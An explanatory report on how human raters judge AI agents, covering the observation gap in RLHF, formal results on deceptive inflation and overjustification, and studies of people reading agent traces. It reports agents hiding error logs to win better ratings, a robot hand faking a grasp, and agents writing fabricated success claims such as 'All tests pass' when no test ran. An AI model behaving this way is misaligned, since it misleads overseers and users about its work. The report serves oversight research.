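# Giving human raters richer observations: full traces, tools and more time

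## What human raters see and what they miss

AI developers rely on people, called raters, to judge what their systems produce. Raters typically read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, or read a single answer and decide whether it is correct. Each judgement they record is called a label. Developers use labels to train systems, by rewarding the kinds of output that raters approve of, and to test them, by counting how often raters approve. Both uses depend heavily on whether raters can tell good outputs from bad ones.

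When a model's output is a few paragraphs of text, the rater can see all of it on screen. But many current systems are agents, which carry out a task over many steps by browsing websites, running commands or editing files, and a rater may see only a small part of that work. The direct remedy is to show raters more of it and give them tools and more time to check it.

### How labels train a model

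The usual way of training on labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers have used it, or variants of it, on ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude, as Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The modern form of the method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who worked with Atari games and simulated robots rather than chatbots. It runs in a loop:

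1. The model in training, called the policy, acts in its environment and produces trajectories. A trajectory is everything that happened in one run: the states of the environment and the policy's actions, in order.
2. A rater watches two short clips cut from these trajectories and marks which is better, or that they are equally good, or that no comparison is possible.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' labels. It gives each moment of behaviour a score, and the clip with the higher total should be the one the rater prefers.
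4. The policy learns to act in whatever way earns the highest score from the reward model, and new clips go to the raters.

The third step links scores to labels by predicting that the rater picks the first clip with probability $e^{R_1}/(e^{R_1}+e^{R_2})$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two clips' total scores. Equal totals give 50%, a one-point lead for the first clip gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%.

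The reward model is meant to save raters' time. Christiano and colleagues needed labels on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 labels. The labeling took less than an hour of a rater's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and raters took an average of three to five seconds per comparison.

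So the policy trains on a prediction of which clip the rater would pick after a brief look, rather than on what the rater wants. Anything outside the clip can affect the label only through the rater's guesses about it.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Random mistakes are fairly harmless because they tend to cancel out as labels accumulate. But when a mistake comes from a fact the clip doesn't show, every rater who watches that clip is likely to make it, and collecting more labels only pushes the reward model further toward the wrong answer.

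### The observation gap

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a direct flight to Lisbon on 3 May with a fare that allows changes. The agent searches three airline sites, picks a flight, fills in the passenger's details and presses "pay". An error page appears. The agent presses "pay" again, the page reloads, and the agent tells the user that the flight is booked.

A rater who sees only the final answer has the user's request, the closing message, and whatever details of airline, date and price the agent put into that message. The rater does not see:

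- the error page, or the second press of the button;
- the date and fare that the agent actually selected;
- the cheaper or better flights it passed over;
- what personal details it typed in, and on which sites;
- whether the airline has a reservation in the passenger's name.

The observation gap is the difference between what happened in a trajectory and what the rater can see of it. If two runs end in the same message but only one actually made a reservation, a rater who sees only the message has no basis for labeling them differently. The reward model trained on those labels then has no basis for scoring them differently.

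The obvious way to narrow the gap is to give raters the trace, a readable record of the trajectory that includes tool calls, command output, screenshots and messages. In the Lisbon case, the trace would contain the error page but might still not show whether the reservation exists. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's January 2026 guide to testing agents, uses a flight booking to make this point. The agent may end by announcing a booking, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains one. The guide also mentions WebArena, a set of browser tasks with automatic scoring. For some of these tasks, the scoring software looks up the order in the site's own data instead of relying on the confirmation page. A rater with every screenshot would have only the confirmation page as evidence of the order.

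Errors of this sort occur in mundane work. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an agent that orders groceries, books reservations and buys event tickets through a browser. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 requests resembling those it expected from users and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong recipient, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. OpenAI does not report how the agent described these runs to the user, but a message such as "I've set your reminder" would not reveal that the date was wrong.

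Ordinary chat products have the gap too. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the web pages the model read, and that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed it to train on such feedback. They also construct a small example in which an agent installs graphics-card software. In both runs the installation fails, but in one the agent discards the error messages before they reach the log. A rater who takes a clean log as a good sign prefers that run, and the training then rewards hiding errors. (The example is the starting point for a mathematical treatment of when partial observation makes RLHF go wrong.)

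### The robot hand

The best-known real case comes from the same 2017 project as the backflip. The researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and raters judged its attempts from video. According to OpenAI, the robot instead placed its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding it. This was easier than grasping and looked much the same in a flat image, so raters approved. The reward model then learned to score such attempts highly, and the policy kept producing them.

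The researchers responded by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which made it easy for raters to estimate depth. OpenAI reports that this dealt with the problem, but it gives no figures for how the labels changed. The evidence is an anecdote and an animation rather than a controlled comparison.

The anecdote is still useful because the cause of the error is so clear. The raters judged correctly what they could see, but they could not see how far the hand was from the ball. Fixing this did not require more skilled raters or longer clips, and once the researchers knew what was missing, it was easy to supply. With the Lisbon booking, nobody can say in advance which of a hundred details will be missing, so the remedies for agents tend towards showing raters everything.

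### Three reasons a rater errs

Not every wrong label comes from a bad camera angle. Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguish errors from missing information, errors from limited time or attention, and errors on tasks that are too hard for the rater to judge. (They treat separately the danger that a model learns to mislead its raters.)

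A rater can misjudge the Lisbon booking in all three ways. A rater who sees only the closing message has no evidence of the failed payment. A rater who has the whole trace may not have time to find the error page if it is the sixty-first of eighty screenshots. Casper and colleagues add that developers often pay raters per example, which rewards skimming. A rater may also lack the skill to use the evidence, and look at the decisive screenshot without knowing that the fare code on it rules out changes.

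Raters can err because they lack evidence, time or skill, and in practice these causes overlap. Casper and colleagues observe that a shortage of time or attention can amount to partial observation, since a rater who never opens a screenshot learns nothing from it. A rough way to tell the causes apart is to give the same rater unlimited time with the same screen. If the verdict changes, time was the problem. If it doesn't, the next step is to add the missing evidence. If the verdict is still wrong, the problem is probably skill.

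The distinction matters because each remedy works on a different cause. A fuller trace only supplies missing evidence, and because it takes longer to read, it can easily leave the rater short of time. More time helps only when the rater already has the evidence and can understand it.

Tools that let raters run a program or search the web mostly supply evidence, including some that no trace contains, such as how the finished program behaves on an input the agent never tried. Tools can also make up for some lack of skill, since a rater who cannot follow the code can still see that the program crashes.

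Richer observations don't give raters expertise they lack. Casper and colleagues class missing information and lack of time as tractable problems, but the difficulty of judging hard tasks as a fundamental one. They cite, among other evidence, a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people judging model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. If that result carries over to agents, traces and time can improve the judgments of a given pool of raters only up to a point, and only better tools or better-qualified raters would improve them further.

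### What developers disclose

Developers publish little about what their own raters see, and less about training than about testing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. One item covers the instructions a company gives to the people who produce its training data, which is about as close as the index comes to covering what raters see. That item is one of 34 on the resources that go into a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored three points or fewer on those 34 items, while IBM scored all 34.

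The Operator system card is typical. OpenAI says it used supervised learning, reinforcement learning and demonstrations by human trainers, but its description of the training does not mention whether raters judged the agent's runs or, if they did, what they were shown.

ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), on an agent that operates computers and phones, gives more detail. Its annotators work inside the live environment. At each decision point, the model proposes actions along with its reasoning, and the annotator accepts one or substitutes a better one, then watches the result. This closes much of the observation gap, but it produces examples for the model to imitate, not labels for a reward model. For the later reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks, ByteDance uses a version of the model itself as the reward model. This reward model receives the full text history but only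 the last five screenshots, because more would not fit in its input. It would have no record of an error page from twenty steps earlier unless the text mentioned it.

Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model on a set of web tasks by having three raters judge each run and taking the majority verdict, which gave a success rate of 69.0%. It instructed the raters to look closely at the goal, the steps the agent took and the final answer, and printed these instructions in *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (October 2025). The raters therefore saw some form of trace, but DeepMind does not specify how it displayed the steps or how long raters spent on them.

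In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested models on professional work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents. Experts in each occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work to rank, one of them often by a human professional. The paper's description of the grading doesn't mention traces, but the experts knew the work and spent over an hour on the average comparison.

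Withholding traces from the experts is more defensible than it may sound, because a rater can open and check a spreadsheet, unlike a flight booking. A trace would also have revealed which work came from a machine. The experts caught invented data and miscalculations, but how many they missed is unknown, and two experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

Anthropic recommends combining outcome grading with some reading of transcripts. Its guide advises developers to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. Developers should check the real outcome, such as the reservation in the database, rather than the agent's account of it. Anthropic's own staff also regularly read transcripts, and as a rule they do not take a test score at face value until someone has done so, since a transcript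 can reveal whether the agent made a real mistake or the grading rejected a good solution. Most of the scoring in the guide is automatic, and people read only a sample of the runs because, Anthropic says, reading transcripts is slow, does not scale, and tires reviewers.

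## A formal model of what extra observation can fix

Lang and colleagues built a mathematical model around the agent that discards its error messages. They changed one assumption in the standard account of RLHF, so that the rater sees an observation of the trajectory rather than the trajectory itself. The other assumptions are generous. Raters have settled values, make only random mistakes when they can see everything, and supply unlimited labels. Any failure in the model therefore comes from the observation gap alone, which makes it useful for studying what closing that gap would fix.

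### What RLHF ends up maximising

The model needs three ingredients:

- The true return $G(s)$ is how good the trajectory $s$ really is by the rater's own standards. It adds up a reward for each state that the trajectory passes through.
- The observation function $O(s)$ gives what the rater sees of the trajectory. Different trajectories can produce the same observation.
- The belief $B(s' \mid o)$ is the probability, in the rater's mind, that trajectory $s'$ happened, given the observation $o$.

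A rater who can't tell which trajectory happened has to judge by an average. They take every trajectory that could lie behind the observation, weight its return by how likely they think it is, and add up the results:

$$(B \cdot G)(o) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')$$

When the rater compares two runs, these averages take the place of the true totals in Christiano and colleagues' formula. The training software makes no allowance for this. It treats the labels as if the rater had seen everything, and works back from them to scores: if raters prefer one run 73% of the time, it must be one point better. With enough labels, the score it assigns to a trajectory is the rater's average for whatever that trajectory looked like:

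$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = (B \cdot G)(O(s))$$

(The scores may all be off by the same constant, which doesn't change which policy is best.) The policy then learns to maximise the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of the average of $G$, which means it learns to produce runs that look good to the rater.

The formal case for richer observations is that if every trajectory looks different to the rater, and the rater interprets each one correctly, $G_{\text{obs}}$ equals $G$ and the problem disappears.

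### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the damage with two errors. The overestimation error of a trajectory is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which $G$ exceeds $G_{\text{obs}}$, or zero if it doesn't. For a policy, each error is averaged over the trajectories the policy produces.

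A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to another policy, if it has a higher overestimation error and a higher average score from the rater. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive. A policy shows *overjustification*, again relative to another policy, if it has a lower underestimation error but a lower true return. It makes its good work easier to see, but does worse overall as a result. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could report on last week in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan, but instead spends the whole hour on the report. The advisor is better informed, but the student is worse off because they lose the planning time.

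Their main theorem (Theorem 4.5) is that deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only ways RLHF can fail in this setting. Suppose the policy with the best scores, which RLHF favours, isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't get the best scores. Then the policy RLHF favours must show at least one of these failures relative to the truly best one. This follows because, for any policy, the average score minus the true return equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Moving from the truly best policy to the one RLHF favours raises the score and lowers the true return, so that difference grows. It can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

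The theorem assumes that a given trajectory always produces the same observation. It describes the policy that maximizes the learned scores, so experiments with trained language models are needed to show how close ordinary training comes to that policy.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example do not come from the paper. An agent tries to install some software. A successful install is worth 5, a failure with a visible error is worth 0, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −1, because the user has a broken system and doesn't know it. The rater sees a short log, which is clean after either a success or a hidden failure. The rater believes a clean log means success 80% of the time, and therefore scores both outcomes at $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 3.8$.

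| Outcome | True return | Score from the short log | Score from the full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install succeeds | 5 | 3.8 | 5 |
| Install fails, error visible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Install fails, error hidden | −1 | 3.8 | −1 |

After an install fails, hiding the error earns 3.8 and reporting it earns 0. A rater comparing the two directly would prefer the hidden failure about 98% of the time.

If half of all installs fail, a policy that reports its failures has an average true return of 2.5 but an average score of only 1.9. A policy that hides them has an average true return of 2 but an average score of 3.8. Hiding failures raises the overestimation error from 0 to 2.4, so it is deceptive inflation. If the rater instead sees the full log, recorded somewhere the agent can't edit, the scores match the true returns and the policy that reports its failures scores higher.

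In Lang and colleagues' own version, the agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. If it hides a failed CUDA install, the log looks as if it never tried. A failed attempt is 5 points worse than no attempt, and hiding the failure subtracts a further $r$ points. If the CUDA install is likely enough to work to be worth trying, the agent does better by hiding a failure unless the rater assigns a hidden failure a probability above $5/(5+r)$. With $r = 1$, that threshold is about 83%. Lang and colleagues also trained policies on the labels of a simulated rater, and the policies switched from hiding to reporting exactly where the formula predicts.

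Telling raters to be more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. If the CUDA install has less than a one in three chance of working, the agent should stop after the drivers, but a very suspicious rater takes stopping for a concealed failure. The result is overjustification, in which RLHF favours attempting the install with full logging, mostly to show the rater that nothing is hidden. As long as the install has any chance of working, no level of suspicion makes RLHF favour stopping.

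It would help if raters' beliefs kept up with the policy. In the numerical illustration, a policy that always hides failures produces a clean log every time, but only half of those logs are real successes. A rater who knew this would score a clean log at 2, which is that policy's true average. Under the policy that reports failures, a clean log always means success, so the same rater would score it at 5, for an average of 2.5. The reporting policy again scores higher, even though the rater never sees the full log. Lang and colleagues prove that this works in general for a rater who knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly, but they call those conditions unrealistic. A policy changes throughout training, and a rater's sense of what a clean log usually means will tend to lag behind.

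Without such knowledge, there may be no good way to label. Lang and colleagues describe a case where no labelling rule leads the policy to learn the best action. That action usually looks just like a mediocre one but occasionally ends in a visibly different outcome. If raters favour the shared appearance, the policy learns the mediocre action, which produces that appearance every time. If they favour the other outcome, the policy learns to produce that outcome directly.

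### If the rater may miss the decisive line

The full log fixes the scores only if the rater takes it in. Extend the illustration (again, this step is not in the paper) by supposing that the full log has thousands of lines and that the rater notices the one that reveals the hidden failure with probability $q$. If they notice it, they score the run at −1. If they don't, the log looks clean and they score it at 3.8. The average rating of a hidden failure is then

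$$-1 \times q + 3.8 \times (1 - q) = 3.8 - 4.8q$$

A reported failure still scores 0. If the reward model learns the average rating, hiding errors increases the policy's expected reward until $q$ exceeds $3.8/4.8$, or about 79%. A rater who catches the line in three logs out of four ($q = 0.75$) therefore still trains the policy to hide its errors.

The exact figure shouldn't carry much weight, because it moves with the assumptions:

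- If raters choose between pairs of runs instead of giving ratings, $G_{\text{obs}}$ no longer describes exactly what the reward model learns, because the same run now looks different on different occasions. Considering only comparisons between hidden and reported failures, raters prefer the hidden one more often than not until $q$ reaches about 67%.
- A rater who knows that they are reading the full log may trust it more when they find nothing wrong. If they adjust their belief correctly for their own chance of noticing, the threshold for average ratings rises to about 83%.
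- If a hidden failure is worth −10 instead of −1, a clean log scores only 2 and the threshold falls to about 17%. The worse the hidden outcome, the more each detection counts.

So partial attention can be enough when the stakes are high and raters already have doubts, but it can fall well short when hidden failures are only mildly bad. Researchers would need to measure how often raters miss errors in real traces.

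### When more output is the problem

Overjustification matters for anyone who plans to show raters more, because a policy can respond by producing more to show. In Lang and colleagues' second example, an agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installer logs only errors, so a successful install leaves no message. The agent can add a "verbose" setting that logs everything, but the rater doesn't want the long log. If NumPy doesn't appear in the log, the rater has to guess whether the agent installed it with the default setting or skipped it.

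Compared with stopping after Python, a successful NumPy install gains 5 points and a failed one loses 1. In the simulations, the install works half the time, and the verbose log reduces the gain from a success by 1 point. The best policy is to attempt the install quietly, which gains 2 points on average, compared with 1.5 for the verbose install.

RLHF never leads to the quiet install, which is the right behaviour, however much the rater trusts that silence means success. When that trust is above 30%, skipping NumPy scores best because it leaves the same silent log as a successful quiet install, with no risk of a visible error. Below 30%, the verbose install scores best because it is the only way to get credit for the work. When Lang and colleagues trained policies with trust at 90% and at 10%, the first skipped the install and the second used the verbose one.

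The low-trust rater has an accurate picture of what happened, but the result is still worse than it should be because the agent controls how much evidence there is and the labels reward it for evidence. A record made by the environment, and short enough to read, would give the rater the same information without that incentive. A developer who just asks raters to reward well-documented runs would probably strengthen the incentive.

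### When labels determine the true return

So far, the training software has been built on the false assumption that the rater sees everything. If the developer instead knows exactly what the rater saw and believed, they might be able to correct for the rater's incomplete view and recover the true return from the labels.

Sometimes it is. Lang and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.2) that the labels determine the return function up to a constant and a leftover part that they call the *ambiguity*. Two return functions produce the same labels if the difference between them averages out to zero, under the rater's beliefs, for every possible observation. The set of such differences is $\ker B$. But a return function also has to be a sum of rewards for individual states, which rules some of them out. Writing $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ for the functions that are sums of this kind, the ambiguity is

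$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

If it contains only zero, unlimited labels determine the return function up to a constant; otherwise, no number of labels can.

The short log in the numerical illustration shows how this can fail. From the labels, the developer can work out that a clean log is worth 3.8 points more than a visible failure. The developer also knows that the rater gives a clean log an 80% chance of being a success, so 3.8 must be a weighted average of the values of success and hidden failure. The true values, 5 for success and −1 for hidden failure, fit, but so do 3 and 7, because $0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 7 = 3.8$. A policy trained on the wrong pair would prefer a hidden failure to a success.

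Finer observation reduces the ambiguity by separating trajectories that previously looked the same to the rater. If $k$ trajectories share one observation, the rater's average fixes one combination of their returns and leaves $k-1$ values open, before counting any constraints from the state rewards. Ten such trajectories leave nine values open. If an extra screenshot splits them into two groups of five, each group leaves four open, for a total of eight. Lang and colleagues give the count for a single group, and it follows that each new distinction removes one unknown. The count is a poor guide to which evidence to add first, because separating a real booking from a failed one removes no more unknowns than separating two equally good seats.

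The ambiguity can vanish even when observation is incomplete. In the NumPy example, the rater can't tell a quiet success from a skipped install, but the labels are still enough for the developer to work out the value of each. The developer starts with the return of a run that installs Python and then visibly fails at NumPy. Removing the penalty for the visible failure, which they can learn from runs that never installed Python, gives the return of skipping NumPy. They can then work out the value of the quiet success from the rater's average for a silent log.

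The ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful install produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The labels are therefore compatible with a return function that scores runs much higher when error messages are off.

Noise is less harmful than missing information. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the rater gets the right signal about which of two actions occurred only two thirds of the time. The actions are worth −1 and 2, but the rater's average ratings are 0 and 1, so the gap shrinks from three points to one. A developer who knows how unreliable the signal is can correct for this and recover the true gap. The same is true when the rater may miss a line in the log. Ordinary RLHF needs the rater to notice the line 79% of the time, but if a developer knew the probability of noticing it, $q$, and the rater's beliefs exactly, any $q$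 above zero would in principle be enough, given enough labels.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulations. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while RLHF that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. The failure was a CUDA case with remaining ambiguity. Ambiguity also remained in one of the successes, which they attribute to luck. When no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. When some remains, the correction can make the result worse, and they construct a case where ordinary RLHF finds the best action but a learner with a perfect model of the rater might not.

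### Modelling the rater's beliefs instead

These results suggest that instead of showing raters more, developers could work out what raters believed was happening from what they saw. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea. If the developer knows that the rater believed the robot hand was holding the ball, the developer can interpret the rater's approval as approval of holding the ball, not of hovering in front of it.

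People don't form probabilities over complete trajectories, so Lang and Forré assume that raters think in terms of features, such as whether code is valid, simple or insecure. Each feature has a value to the rater, and a trajectory's return is the sum of these values, weighted by how strongly each feature is present. The rater's score uses the features they *believe* are present. A developer who knows those beliefs can work out the value of each feature from the scores and apply those values to the features that are actually present.

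The paper's coding example shows what this requires. A rater judges four blocks of code. Only one has a security vulnerability, and the rater misses it. The scores then contain no information about how much the rater dislikes vulnerabilities, so a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the data perfectly. Adding a fifth block with a vulnerability that the rater notices resolves the ambiguity, even though the rater still misses the first one. More generally, the ambiguity is resolved if the rater's beliefs about the runs they see cover, in combination, the features that can occur in any run.

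Belief modelling still needs good observations, because it can't detect a type of failure that raters never recognise. It could reduce how often raters need a full view, perhaps to a sample of runs.

The other assumptions are demanding. Returns have to be a weighted sum of features, and the rater has to state scores directly (Lang and Forré cover choices between pairs in an appendix). The learned return function has to take whole trajectories as input and identify what actually happened in them. The developer also needs a model of the rater's beliefs, including mistaken ones. This model can be inexact, but it has to be flexible enough to express the rater's true values and beliefs without being so flexible that the ambiguity comes back.

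Lang and Forré propose building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which seem to encode many human concepts in a usable form. The hard part is reproducing what the rater fails to understand. They suggest prompting the AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and the paper has no experiments.

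Their most practical suggestion, for cases where the rater's view is missing information, is to train the reward model on exactly what the rater saw and give it the full trajectory only later, when it scores the policy. For the Lisbon booking, the reward model would learn from closing messages that raters like confirmed flights, then check the trace for signs of a confirmation. This is ordinary RLHF with one change, so it would be fairly easy to test. It depends on the reward model generalizing from short messages to long traces, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

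### What the model leaves out

In Lang and colleagues' model, reading takes no effort. The rater's beliefs take into account everything on the screen, whether it is a two-line log or eighty screenshots. The penalty for verbose logs lowers the value of the run but not the rater's understanding of it. The probability $q$ in the illustration corrects for this only crudely, and it treats attention as constant. In practice, a longer trace probably makes any given line easier to miss. If so, adding evidence could make labels worse, which can't happen in a model where a full view always gives true scores.

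The model also assumes that a rater who sees the whole trajectory knows how good it is, apart from random mistakes. Lang and Forré relax this assumption by allowing a rater to see the whole trajectory and still misjudge it, as with the missed vulnerability, but they take the rater's skill as given and don't ask how to raise it.

The model also makes the simplifying assumption that observations depend on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions. Lang and colleagues therefore set aside the case where an AI system simply tells its rater that all is well. Their example is a system that manages someone's assets and assures them that the assets are growing when they aren't. In the Lisbon booking, the rater has little besides a message of that kind.

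Finally, the model assumes that labels are free and unlimited. Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few expensive labels based on full observation with many cheap ones based on partial observation, but they don't analyse it. Their theorems can establish that a full trace would remove an ambiguity, but not whether paying one rater to read the trace for an hour is a better use of money than paying twenty raters to read the closing message.

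## Showing raters the full record of an agent's actions

In the mathematical model, a rater who sees the whole trajectory scores it correctly. A real trace omits part of the trajectory, and the rater has to read it. Several studies from 2026 give some idea of how much people learn from reading traces.

### What a trace contains

Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft whose agent browses the web and runs code, produces a fairly typical trace. It includes:

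- a plan, which the user can edit before the agent starts;
- a line of text for each action, such as a click or a search, often with the agent's reason for it;
- short summaries of groups of actions;
- browser screenshots, with links from the actions to the matching images;
- the final answer, with a summary of how the agent reached it.

A coding agent's trace has fewer images and more commands and command output. (Many traces also include the model's written reasoning, which raises problems of its own.)

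The software that runs the agent records tool calls, command output and screenshots as they occur, but the agent writes the plan, the descriptions and the summaries, and it can get them wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The text of the trace listed three items added to the cart, and the user believed it, but the agent had added only two.

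A judge with only screenshots may also fail work that an agent really did, because agents that work mainly through the command line produce few screenshots. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an AI judge the terminal output and tool responses as well. GPT 5.5 then scored 85.0% on a set of desktop tasks, against a published score of 45.1%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the higher one counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

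### Errors that the final answer hides

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces one such error through a 223-step run. A user wants a three-day trip from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale for at most $1,200. Early on, the agent finds a flat for $317 a night but records that as the price for two nights. It later checks the budget more than once and even corrects a different arithmetic mistake, but it never corrects the lodging figure. The flights and the flat alone cost $1,230, which is over the budget. The final itinerary names the flat without giving its price, so a rater who reads only the itinerary can't see the error.

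The trace contains the misreading, but even a careful reader could miss it because the search result didn't state whether the price was per night. A rater also needs to know the task set's pricing rule, which is a matter of skill or background knowledge rather than observation.

Other cases are easier to catch when raters can see the trace. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the agent has to find the wage on the most recent tax return, but it opens the 2023 return although the 2024 return is on the same page. In another, it creates five events in the computer's own calendar instead of the shared one, so nobody receives an invitation. A rater who saw only the agent's final message could miss both errors, because the wrong year's wage could look plausible and a statement that the agent had created five events would be true.

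Some agents also report success without evidence. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of coding agents and found fabricated success in 26% of them. The fabrication usually began after the run could no longer be recovered.

*From Review to Reuse* (2026) has some evidence that people catch more when they look at an agent's steps. Participants checked a finished run whose output was typical office work, such as spreadsheet rows or Slack messages. They succeeded in 1 of 10 cases when they checked only the output, 4 of 8 when they checked the output and the agent's workflow, and 17 of 23 when they also compared sources with each other or reran a step. The numbers are small, and participants chose how to check, so the more careful ones may simply have used more kinds of checks.

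### The agent's own report

Raters would save time if they could rely on an agent's closing report instead of reading its full trace. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) tested how much of an agent's work these reports cover, using 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims.

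On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. The researchers also gave each report to an AI model and had it reconstruct which types of action the agent had taken and how many of each. Its average score was 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect reconstruction.

Many of these omissions are reasonable, because a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, and a rater doesn't need to know about most of the files an agent opened. A report that leaves out many actions is also not a warning sign. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions.

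The main reason not to rely on agents' reports is that they can make claims the logs don't support. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after twelve actions, none of which ran a test. It had only searched for text in the test files. Another said it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contains no push. When the researchers compared 99 claims with the logs by hand, they found support for only 36. The sample excluded claims that simple matching rules had already settled, so this isn't an error rate for reports in general. An AI model given the same 99 claims found support for 66, and the researchers stopped using its verdicts to measure accuracy.

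Reports may also drift towards what the agent meant to do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned each plan $P$, log $L$ and report $R$ into a sequence of action types, such as read, write and execute. They then computed

$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it, and then only reads it again, but reports that it carried out the plan. The report matches all three steps of the plan and two of the three in the log, so the index is $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$. A positive value means that the report is closer to the plan than to the work.

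The median index across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports did not generally match the plan better than they matched the log. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55, and it was typically positive where they departed most. Part of this correlation follows from how the index is defined. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains the plan, and no report can match the plan better than it matches the log. The correlation therefore overstates how much reports drift toward the plan. If the drift is real, though, it is worst in the sessions where agents departed most from their plans, and those are the sessions where a rater most needs an accurate report.

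The log has the advantage that the agent doesn't write it. An agent can still influence the log's contents, for instance by switching off error messages, but the log also records the command that does this. The evidence covers only coding agents, and 83% of the sessions came from one product, Claude Code.

### Three studies of people checking traces

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before. Participants judged the runs as users rather than paid raters, but deciding whether an answer is right is much the same task for both.

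In the first study, participants ran the agent on three tasks at once and could view its trace. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state.

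The other tasks went better, with wrong results in one of nine attempts to order a pizza and five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes. None of these figures measures how often people overlook errors, because participants could notice a problem and still fail to fix it, and they were dividing their attention. Their comments suggest that the trace was hard to use. Most found it wordy or repetitive, and several looked at it only if the final answer seemed odd. One participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website.

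For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display gave the answer in prose with links to supporting screenshots. A specification display listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick for each requirement the agent had met. Participants judged finished runs and could still open the full trace.

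| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

The ranking is only suggestive. Each display had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the specification display may have had errors that were easier to find. Participants also spent the longest on the specification display and went back to the full trace most often when using it, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Eight of the 12 participants had taken part in the first study. Participants could answer that they had too little information, and the researchers counted this as correct on some tasks.

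The third study was a fairer test. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with the original trace and four with a new interface that linked a specification to the relevant steps and screenshots. Half of the answers in each set were wrong, and the researchers balanced the order and which tasks appeared with which display. Participants gave 35 correct verdicts out of 48 (72.9%) with the original trace and 37 out of 48 (77.1%) with the new interface.

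This small gain came from two extra correct verdicts, both on right answers that participants had rejected when using the original trace. Participants didn't catch more errors. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, a false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that people accept as correct) of 46%.

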